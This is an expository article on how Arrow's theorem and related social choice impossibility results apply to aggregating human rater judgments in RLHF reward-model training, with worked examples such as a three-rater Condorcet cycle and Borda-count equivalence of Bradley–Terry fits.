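# Arrow's theorem and related impossibility results for aggregating human feedback

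## Why is training on human feedback a problem of voting?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a formula, such as tone, tact and the right amount of detail. The people who judge the answers, called raters, often disagree, but training produces a single model, so it has to combine their many opinions into one.

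Social choice theory is the mathematical study of that operation, and most of it developed from the study of elections. Its best-known results are impossibility theorems, which list a few properties that a good procedure ought to have and prove that no procedure has all of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the most famous one in 1951. How far these theorems apply to language models depends on how training uses the raters' judgments.

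### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe for training on human feedback dates from 2022, when OpenAI described how it had trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe. It starts with a model that can already follow instructions. This model generates two or more responses to each prompt in a large collection.

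A rater then usually sees two responses and marks the better one. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses at a time and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave thirty-six. Many interfaces also let raters record how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that the most common practice is to discard this information and keep only which response won.

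In the third step the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt a single number. In practice this is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the number. The link between numbers and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

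P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the following loss, summed over all comparisons:

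loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A comparison adds 0.13 to the total if the rater's choice scores two points higher than the alternative, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. When raters contradict each other, the scores settle where a small change would add about as much to the total for some comparisons as it would remove for others.

The last step trains the language model itself, which in this role has the name "policy": a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, write the goal as maximising

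average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. A perfect optimiser would give each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × reward).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. It solves the same optimisation problem, so the raters' disagreements still end up in the policy.

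RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and other AI models supply many of the comparisons. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Using AI comparisons still requires aggregating people's views, but at a different point. In Constitutional AI, the best-known version of this approach, the AI judge works from a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody has to combine people's views to get the list, and then decide what happens when two principles conflict.

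### Error, or a difference of values

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. Fitted to that pair alone, the Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Because the loss depends only on the counts, this gap is the same whether the other 40% misread the prompt or understood it and wanted something else. The policy step then widens the gap. With β at 10 and a starting model that wrote A and B equally often, the ideal policy would write A about 98% of the time. If the 40% made mistakes, this is a good outcome, because training has averaged the mistakes away. If they wanted something else, 40% of raters get the response they prefer less than 2% of the time.

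Standard practice leans towards the first reading and, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one shared truth. That is surely right for sums and dates, but it looks doubtful for much of what people ask chatbots. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two human-labelled datasets: MultiPref, with four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2, with three to five raters for each of about 12,000. They set aside pairs for which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. Raters still disagreed about the better response in some 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

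Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Prompts with two fair interpretations contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in a response, which one rater might catch and another miss, contributed to 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough, because the categories came from 100 examples per dataset and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled 50 new examples from each (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, errors would have to be several times more common than they found for the "noise" reading to explain most of the cases.

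*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a third possibility, which fits neither reading. Some labels may reflect no preference at all, because the rater clicked only to complete the task. No aggregation rule can fix this, and the theorems don't address it because they take preferences as given.

Whichever reading is correct, a single number per response must place A above B, below it or level with it. Equal scores could show that raters were split, but reward models seldom produce them. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict the raters' scores on a five-point scale, with one aggregated label per example. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, and still differed by 1.34 points where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. They also built a version that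 predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, which was better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones. Somebody still has to decide what the policy should do when raters disagree.

Often only one rater judges each pair of responses. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic form of RLHF in which one rater ranks the responses to each prompt. The data then don't show where raters disagree, but training still combines their judgments because the reward model uses the same weights for every prompt. If one rater rewards brevity on one prompt and another rewards thoroughness on the next, their judgments push those weights in conflicting directions.

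### Three raters and a cycle

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. Imagine three responses. Response A recommends gold in one line. Response B says in two lines that the choice depends on the recipient's taste. Response C discusses style, price and occasion at length, then recommends gold.

Rater 1 wants a short answer, with a verdict if possible. Rater 2 dislikes verdicts about a person the model has no information about, but will tolerate one that comes with reasons. Rater 3 doesn't consider "it depends" an answer, and otherwise likes detail.

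| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

This table is a profile, the list of all raters' rankings of the responses to one prompt. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns every profile it accepts into one collective ranking or choice. The most obvious rule is to compare the responses two at a time and let the majority decide each pair. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent.

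Such a circle is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in one-on-one comparisons, and many people regard it as the natural choice whenever it exists. This example has no Condorcet winner because every response loses one comparison. The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, instead ranks responses by how many rivals each beats, summed over all raters. A beats two rivals in rater 1's ranking, none in rater 2's and one in rater 3's, for a total of three. B and C also total three, so the Borda count gives a three-way tie.

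No reward model can reproduce these majorities. To match them, it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), but the first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third. A larger network or more data would not help, because the contradiction arises whenever each option is scored with a single number.

Matching the two-to-one majorities would require three leads of log 2, about 0.69 each, but these sum to 2.08 and the leads must sum to zero. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores, so the reward model predicts an even chance for every comparison, even though every pair actually splits two to one. Because the rewards are equal, the policy step leaves the proportions of A, B and C as they were in the starting model.

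The outcome is stranger when some comparisons are missing, as they usually are. Suppose the developer collected comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but none of C with A. The scores now fit the data perfectly, with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. The model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but two of the three raters prefer C. With the same opinions from the raters, B would have come out on top if the missing comparison had been A with B, and C would have if it had been B with C.

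Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind. Whenever the majorities contain no cycle, some assignment of scores matches all of them. As just argued, scores can never produce a cycle, because the response with the highest score would have to beat every other.

The Bradley–Terry model has to predict the margin of each comparison as well as the winner, and it can get margins wrong even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. If 60% of raters hold the ranking A, B, C and the other 40% hold the exact reverse, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. Scores that match the first two margins imply that A beats C by 69 to 31. So a reward model can predict the winner of every comparison correctly and still be wrong about how divided the raters are.

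A tie-break also doesn't settle what to do with a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters: four rank the options A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The majorities again form a cycle. The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest majority in the cycle (A over B, by 12 to 11), puts B first. All three rules are respected and well studied. A developer who fits a reward model in effect picks such a rule, usually without intending to. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) locates this choice in the loss function, so that changing the loss changes the voting rule.

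### Three theorems, and how they reached AI

One response to all this is to look for a better rule. The theorems limit what such a search can find.

Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule for ranking three or more responses must follow one rater, whatever the others think, if it works for every possible set of rater rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and orders each pair using only the raters' opinions of that pair. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that any rule for picking a single winner from three or more possible winners either always follows one rater or sometimes gives a rater a reason to misreport their preferences. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can work for every possible set of rankings, follow every unanimous preference, and let each of two people decide even one personal matter.

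For decades these results had little to do with machine learning, and few of the computer scientists who studied voting worked on steering AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Mishra as applying Arrow's theorem to RLHF. In December 2023 a workshop in Berkeley brought the two communities together and led to the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues. The twelve of them, including philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers, argue that developers should draw on social choice theory to choose deliberately who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, now covers all three theorems alongside DPO, and by 2026 there was enough work for Halpern and colleagues to survey.

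According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Dai and Fleisig (2024) endorse voting criteria as analytical tools but warn against naively applying the theorems to human feedback, because the policy and the kinds of prompts it receives both change over time.

Halpern and colleagues name two further differences. First, an election has few candidates and every voter can rank them, whereas a prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses. A small sample of raters compares only a tiny fraction of these, so the reward model extrapolates most of the profile. Second, users interact only with the policy trained on the collective ranking, not with the ranking itself, and a reward model that satisfies a voting condition may still lead to a policy that violates it.

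## What exactly does Arrow's theorem say, and does it cover raters and responses?

Arrow's theorem concerns a fixed, finite group of people and a fixed set of at least three options. Here these are the raters and the responses to one prompt. Each rater ranks all the responses, possibly with ties, and the rankings contain nothing about how strongly anyone feels. Arrow looked for aggregation rules that turn such profiles into a collective ranking and meet a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in the form that is now standard:

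- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible profile of rankings.
- Transitive collective ranking: the answer is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Pareto condition: if every rater prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Arrow's independence: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each rater orders A and B.
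- No dictator: there is no rater whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. Put another way, any rule that meets the first four has a dictator.

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to produce a result for every possible profile of preferences. There are 13 ways to rank three responses when ties are possible, so three raters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Arrow required this because people choose a rule before they know what the preferences will be. His reasoning fits training well, since a developer normally picks the loss function before the labels arrive. Arrow accepted that the requirement is too strong where some preferences could never occur.

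Independence is harder to grasp because it compares two profiles. In the necklace example, the raters' rankings were A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Suppose they had instead been B-A-C, C-A-B and B-C-A. Only B has moved relative to the other two, so Arrow's independence requires the same collective order of A and C in both cases. Majority voting meets this requirement here, because C beats A by two to one each time. The Borda count violates it, because A and C originally tied at three points, but now C has three and A has two.

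"Dictator" is also a technical term, and it can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a three-member committee that votes by majority, in which one member always copies a neighbour's opinions. That member is always on the winning side and so counts as a dictator, despite having no influence. The name fits better when the domain is unrestricted, because the dictator then wins even when everyone else disagrees.

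### The proof

The proof below is Amartya Sen's version, which the University of Athens' *Elegant proof of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* sets out in three steps. UC San Diego's *Lecture Notes, May 23, 2011* identify the condition that justifies each inference. A coalition of raters is decisive for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever all its members prefer A to B, whatever the other raters prefer.

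The first step shows that a coalition that can decide one pair of responses can decide every pair. Suppose the aggregate ranking places A above B whenever all members of a coalition G prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. Take a third response, C, and any profile in which all members of G prefer A to C.

1. Unrestricted domain permits a modified profile. In it, the members of G rank A, B, C in that order. Everyone else puts B above both A and C, and keeps their original order of A and C.
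2. The coalition's power puts A above B.
3. Every rater now prefers B to C, so the Pareto condition puts B above C.
4. Transitivity then puts A above C.
5. Each rater orders A and C the same way in both profiles, so Arrow's independence puts A above C in the original profile too.

So G is decisive for A over C, however the other raters rank the two. A similar argument shows that G is decisive for C over B. In this case, G ranks C first, A second and B third, and everyone else puts A below both B and C. Repeating the two arguments shows that G is decisive for every pair of responses.

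The second step shows that a decisive coalition with more than one member always contains a smaller decisive coalition. Split G into two parts, G1 and G2. By unrestricted domain, the raters might have these preferences:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

Everyone in G prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, then G1 has prevailed against everyone else, because only its members prefer A to C. By Arrow's independence, G1 would prevail in every profile with the same division over A and C, so by the first step it is decisive for every pair. If the collective ranking does not put A above C, then C is at least level with A, and transitivity puts B above A. Only members of G2 prefer B to A, so by the same reasoning G2 is decisive for every pair.

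The last step starts from the group of all raters, which is decisive by the Pareto condition. We split the group, keep the decisive part, and repeat until one rater remains. With n raters, this takes at most n − 1 splits. The remaining rater is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator. The argument needs a finite number of raters, because otherwise the splitting might never end.

The table shows the same Condorcet cycle as the necklace example, with groups in place of the three raters. Under majority voting, any two of those raters are decisive, so by the second step one of the two would be a dictator. Majority voting avoids this only because it returns a cycle instead of a ranking.

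Relaxing transitivity a little does not help much. One could require it for strict preferences but not for ties, so that A could tie with C and C with B while A ranked above B. Sen found a rule that meets this weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule produces an oligarchy, a group whose members can impose whatever they agree on and can each veto any collective preference that goes against their own.

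### Where feedback data differ from Arrow's setting

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem directly to RLHF, assuming that every rater ranks every option. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, first list the ways human feedback differs from an election. These differences don't all have the same effect on whether the theorem applies.

The most obvious difference from Arrow's setting is that each rater labels only a few pairs. The theorem still applies, because a developer with complete rankings could discard most of the comparisons, so any rule for sparse data is also a rule for complete rankings. The missing comparisons also create a further problem. Suppose every rater compares A with C and B with C, but nobody compares A with B. The labels are the same whether all the raters rank the responses A, B, C or all rank them B, A,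 C. A rule that uses only the labels has to give the same ranking in both cases, but the Pareto condition requires opposite orders of A and B. A single pair that nobody compares is therefore enough to rule out the Pareto condition, even without requiring independence or excluding dictators.

That conclusion assumes the Pareto condition applies to what raters think. The condition is weaker if it applies only to the comparisons they recorded. Dai and Fleisig make the related point that conditions for reward models must distinguish the responses and judgments in the training data from those outside it.

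Raters are also usually a sample of the people whom the model will affect, but the theorem still applies to the raters in the sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that if no good method exists for one fixed group, then presumably none exists for repeated use with changing groups. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, but an unrepresentative sample is a separate problem, since the theorem would also hold for a perfectly representative panel.

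Dai and Fleisig try to state conditions for the whole population. In their model, each rater has weights on features of the text and values a response by the weighted sum of its features. Unanimity means that if everyone in the population values A above B by more than some margin ε, the reward model's scores for A and B must also differ by more than ε. Their version of the Condorcet condition requires the same whenever A's average value exceeds B's by more than ε.

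A reward model that used the population's average weights would meet both conditions. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because averaging the weights uses strength of preference. Arrow left that out, and a plain comparison does not record it.

Arrow's theorem still holds when a language model can generate an unlimited number of responses, because the proof works with any three responses at a time and doesn't depend on the total number. Conitzer and colleagues note that a developer could also treat other things as the options, such as all possible settings of a network's parameters, or probability distributions over responses. The theorem applies to any of these, provided there are at least three options and raters might rank them in any order.

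Arrow's theorem is somewhat less restrictive when there are many prompts. Applied to each prompt separately, it implies a dictator for each prompt, but different prompts can have different dictators. Suppose each prompt went to a single rater, who ranked all the responses to it, and different prompts went to different raters. If the reward model reproduced each of those rankings exactly, each rater would be a dictator on their own prompts, but nobody would be a dictator overall. This is milder than one person deciding everything, though it may not be a fair way to share power.

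Real reward models cannot treat prompts separately like this, because they use the same weights for all of them. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) compares training on many prompts to an election with many districts, and describes an extreme case in which the model can't tell one prompt from another. Training can then only choose one default behaviour for all prompts. This is like merging the districts into one, and Arrow's theorem applies if there are three or more possible defaults. Actual models fall somewhere between this case and complete separation.

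In 1952 the economist Ian Little objected to Arrow by asking why, if people's tastes changed, the new collective ranking should bear any particular relation to the old one. A committee that votes once might well agree with him and drop Arrow's independence condition, but a developer is less free to do so because the same training procedure handles thousands of prompts, each with its own profile.

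Arrow's independence condition compares only profiles over the same responses. To carry a verdict from one prompt to another, a developer would need a further condition called neutrality, which requires two pairs of responses with the same pattern of preferences to get the same collective order. Parks, and separately Kemp and Ng, proved related impossibility theorems in 1976 that need only one profile and use a neutrality condition in place of Arrow's independence. A reward model uses the text of the responses as well as the votes on them, so it need not be neutral.

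Arrow's ban on dictators is a weak condition. Mishra points out that a rule would satisfy it even if two raters held all the power between them, though hardly anyone would call that democratic. Reward-model training meets a stronger condition, anonymity, which means that swapping two raters' labels doesn't change the result. Its loss is a sum over comparisons and doesn't depend on who made them. Raters who label more pairs still count for more, because they contribute more terms to the sum. With two or more raters, an anonymous rule can't have a dictator, because swapping labels would make a second rater a dictator too, and the two might disagree.

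Standard training therefore can't give up the ban on dictators. It can't give up transitivity either, because a reward model's scores always form a ranking. Unless raters' preferences are orderly enough to avoid the impossibility, training has to violate the Pareto condition or Arrow's independence condition.

### Arrow's theorem for samples

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves versions of the theorem in which both the people and the issues are sampled. The population may be infinite, and each issue has N possible outcomes. In RLHF, the issues would be prompts and the outcomes responses. Each draw selects an issue at random, with important issues more likely to come up, and records one random person's ranking of its outcomes. The rule must use a finite number of draws to produce a ranking for every issue.

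More data cures the sampling error. Suppose a rule gives each possible output a score for how well it agrees with each sampled ranking, and then picks the output with the best average. Qiu shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average score in the whole population is within 2ε of the best possible if

number of draws ≥ (c/ε²) × [number of issues × N log N + log(1/δ)],

where c is a constant. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many draws.

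More data doesn't remove the conflict between Arrow's conditions. Qiu restates the Pareto condition and Arrow's independence so that the chance of violating them must shrink exponentially as the sample grows. Qiu also adds a condition called convergence, which requires the rule to settle on one order of A and B unless the population is evenly split between them. This excludes a rule that follows one randomly drawn person, because that person's ranking would vary from sample to sample.

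If each issue has at least three outcomes and the rule may return any combination of rankings, no rule meets all three conditions. Qiu proves this by dividing the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each voting like one person. An odd number of blocs cannot tie on any pair, so convergence makes the rule's result certain in the limit, and Arrow's original theorem then applies. Qiu needs no separate ban on dictators because the draws are anonymous. If any group with less than half the population could dictate, so could another group of the same size, and the two could have opposite preferences.

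A trained model can't produce every combination of rankings, and Qiu's stronger theorem allows for that. The order "A over B" is privileged if any available output that puts B over A remains available when the two swap places. The impossibility still holds if privileged orders form a loop through three or more outcomes of some issue, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Such a loop implies that the rule could rearrange those outcomes in any way, as in Arrow's setting but on a smaller scale.

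The proof of the stronger theorem also uses a Condorcet cycle. Suppose two thirds of the population prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A. If the smaller group prevails, a group of less than half the population is decisive, which anonymity forbids. If the larger group prevails, Qiu splits it into groups of two ninths and four ninths of the population and gives the three groups cyclic preferences. One of the two new groups must then be decisive, which anonymity also forbids because both are smaller than half the population.

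When there is no loop, all the conditions can sometimes hold together. Qiu constructs a case by sorting the outcomes into blocks of one or two, fixing the order of the blocks in advance, and letting a majority decide within each block of two. In the necklace example, C might always come last, with the raters deciding only between A and B. This is a serious drawback, because C would come last even if all three raters liked it best. Qiu's Pareto condition would still hold, because it compares only outputs that the rule can return. Qiu leaves open whether every loop-free set of outputs permits such a rule.

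Qiu also considers issues with only two outcomes, and gives the preference labels used to train language models as an example. With no third outcome, Arrow's independence condition rules nothing out, and choosing the available output that agrees with the most sampled votes works well. This does not by itself exempt RLHF from Arrow's theorem, because although RLHF mostly collects judgments on two responses at a time, a reward model has to combine those judgments into one ranking.

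In the necklace example, the three raters cast nine votes on the three pairs. The rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each agree with five of the nine, and no ranking agrees with more. Whichever of these rankings the rule picks, it overrides a majority on one pair because of the votes on the other two, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

Qiu's setting still assumes more than ordinary feedback data provides. Each draw contains a complete ranking of an issue's outcomes, and the guarantees assume that the same issue keeps recurring as the sample grows. MultiPref has only four raters per pair, which is far from that limit.

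## Which of Arrow's conditions do actual training pipelines give up?

Standard RLHF accepts any set of labels, always returns a ranking and has no dictator, so it has to give up the Pareto condition or Arrow's independence. A reward model that can assign any score to each response gives up only independence, but one that computes scores from a limited set of features can also violate the Pareto condition. Other pipelines keep independence, either by not producing a ranking or by letting one person's views determine the ranking.

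### Independence

If every rater compares every pair of responses, and training can freely set a separate score for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by Borda count.

The proof uses only the slope of the loss. If r(A) rises slightly, the loss from A's comparisons with a rival changes in proportion to the wins the model predicts for A minus the wins A actually had. At the minimum these changes cancel out, so A's predicted wins over all its rivals add up to its actual wins. With n raters,

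n × [σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) + …] = Borda count of A.

Comparing each response with itself adds half a win per rater to both sides. The left side becomes n × f(r(A)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(Z)) over all responses Z. Because f is the same for every response and always rises with t, one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Several people, including Bradley and Terry, rediscovered it, and Siththaranjan and others restated the result for RLHF in 2024.

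The Borda count violates Arrow's independence, so this kind of training does too. Take five raters, two of whom change their minds about C:

| | Three raters | Two raters | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B, C | B, C, A | B 7, A 6, C 2 |
| After | A, B, C | B, A, C | A 8, B 7, C 0 |

In both rows, the same three raters prefer A to B and the other two prefer B to A, so Arrow's independence condition requires the collective order of A and B to stay the same. The Borda count reverses that order from one row to the other.

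Before the change, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters prefer B. This happens because B won all five comparisons with C, and raising B's single score to fit those wins also raises its predicted win rate against A. After the change, C loses every comparison, so its best-fitting score falls without limit, while A's lead over B settles at log(3/2), or about 0.41. A small penalty on large scores would keep C's score finite and leave the Borda order unchanged.

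The policy step magnifies the reversal. With β at 10 and a starting model that produced the three responses equally often, the ideal policy would produce A less than 5% of the time before the change and about 98% of the time after it. Three of the five raters rank A first both before and after the change, which makes A the Condorcet winner in both cases.

People disagree about whether this is a flaw. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses that most raters find acceptable over responses that some love and others dislike. Critics reply that it rewards blandness. One can also argue in its defence that the two raters who at first ranked C between B and A probably cared more about getting B, and that a good rule should take this into account.

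But C's influence depends on how often the developer samples it. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair at random from the same pool. With the first set of rankings, B scores higher than A if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A scores higher if C makes up less. Adding near-duplicates of C to the pool would also shift the scores in B's favor. This doesn't conflict with the Bradley–Terry model's assumption of Luce's choice axiom, a different condition that is also often called "independence".

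### The Pareto condition

The Borda count satisfies the Pareto condition. If every rater prefers A to B, then each rater ranks A above B and above everything B beats, so A gets a higher Borda score. A reward model that can assign any score to each response therefore never reverses a unanimous preference when it has all the comparisons.

Such a model would be useless in practice, because it couldn't score a response that was missing from its training data. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, with the same weights for every response. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) analyse the simplest case, a linear reward, where a response's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only the final layer that outputs the score.

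They prove that a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference even when every rater supplies a complete ranking that a linear reward could produce. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry training and most other standard losses. Here is their construction with labels and numbers added. Six responses differ in length and accuracy, both measured relative to C:

| Response | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
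| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the raters value a response at its length plus three times its accuracy, so they rank the responses in the order of the table. The others care only about brevity and rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. The only pair the two groups agree on is C′ and C. Both prefer C′, which is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate.

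Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all fifteen pairs gives length a weight of about 0.42 and accuracy a weight of about 0.09. C′ therefore scores about 0.04 less than C, although every rater prefers C′. The best-fitting scores for the A, B and C groups are roughly evenly spaced, and so are their lengths, so length alone explains most of the data. The unanimous comparison moves the weights only slightly in the right direction, because it is one pair out of fifteen and the two responses barely differ.

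The same example breaks a condition called pairwise majority consistency. This says that if the majority preferences form a ranking, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, then it should. Here the majority's ranking is the order of the table, and a linear reward could produce it. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a wrong parameter value in the original proof, but say that correcting it saves the theorem.)

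The harm in this example is small, since C and C′ are nearly identical, and the theorem doesn't establish how often such reversals happen. Large groups of raters seldom agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) argue in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A response could then be both more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward.

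Hollender and Kraiczy also show that more flexible reward models can fail in the same way. They construct counterexamples for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, and they conjecture that the result extends to transformers. However, larger models require counterexamples with more responses. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. A model that is flexible enough for its data behaves as if it could give each response any score, so the risk of this failure depends on the size of the model relative to the variety of the data.

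One possible fix is to keep the loss and change how much each comparison counts. In the example above, counting the comparison of C′ with C five times would put C′ ahead. But a developer would have to know that this pair needed the extra weight, and data with one rater per pair don't show which preferences are unanimous.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a more general result for linear rewards under idealised conditions. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two raters weight the features differently, training satisfies the Pareto condition. Each rater's loss then depends only on the size of the model's weights and how closely their direction matches that of the rater's own weights. If the model got a unanimous preference wrong, rotating its weights could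 bring them closer in direction to every rater's at once. That would lower everyone's loss, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

Equal lengths are easy to arrange by rescaling. Covering directions evenly is much harder, because a language model can have thousands of internal features, and even coverage isn't enough without equal lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones to get closer to the ideal, but they don't prove how close is close enough. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even in the ideal case. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable there, since it would make the model switch entirely from one group's weights to another's when support moved from 49% to 51%.

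Sometimes no choice of weights can satisfy the conditions. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three responses, A, B and C, with a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A linear reward can rank them A, B, C or C, B, A, but it can't put B first.

A linear reward can rank every required pair correctly unless some weighted average of the feature differences (winner minus loser) is exactly zero. No linear reward can put B first, because the differences are +1 (B minus A) and −1 (B minus C), which average to zero.

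A linear reward with thousands of features can usually produce any ranking of a handful of responses to a single prompt. Linearity is a constraint because the same weights have to work for every prompt in the dataset.

When the test fails, Nasipuri and colleagues let each response's score deviate from the weighted sum and look for the smallest total deviation that restores the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. This always works for the responses in the data, but it provides no correction for new ones. They therefore propose a second method that also penalises the errors the weighted sum makes without these deviations. On a dataset with labels from individual raters, this method broke the two conditions about 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model, but most of the violations remained.

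### Transitivity

A developer can avoid this trade-off by not requiring a ranking. Simple majority voting on each pair satisfies the other four conditions, but the results can form cycles.

The trained counterpart is a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses as input and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first, without scoring either one separately. For the necklace example, it could correctly predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. This guarantee also weakens when the model uses the same weights for all pairs, because labels on one pair can then change its prediction for another. Halpern and colleagues describe methods, such as Nash learning, that train a policy directly on these predictions.

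According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several labels per pair, keep only the majority's choice, and then fit an ordinary reward model. The model's scores form a ranking, and that ranking is transitive even when the majority votes are not, so the pipeline must give up another of Arrow's conditions.

After the vote, all the labels for a pair have the same winner, so the Borda theorem implies that responses are ranked by how many rivals they beat by majority, which is Copeland's rule. In the five-rater example, A beats both B and C by majority before and after the two raters change their minds, so A comes first both times. Taking the vote before fitting can therefore change which response wins.

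Copeland's rule still violates Arrow's independence condition. In the necklace example, every response beats one other, so all three tie. Suppose rater 2 switches from B, C, A to B, A, C. Now A beats both others, B beats one and C beats none. A has moved ahead of B, although no rater changed how they rank A against B.

Voting first also discards the size of each majority, so a three-to-two split counts the same as a unanimous five-to-zero vote. With free scores, the Pareto condition still holds. If everyone prefers response A to response B, then A beats B and every response that B beats, so A still ranks above B.

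The lost information matters when scores are linear. Ge and colleagues prove that a loss based on majority choices restores pairwise majority consistency, but that every linear rule that uses only those choices violates the Pareto condition for some profile. Their proof uses majority preferences that form a ranking no linear reward can produce. Any ranking the rule returns must therefore reverse at least one majority, which violates the Pareto condition if that majority was unanimous.

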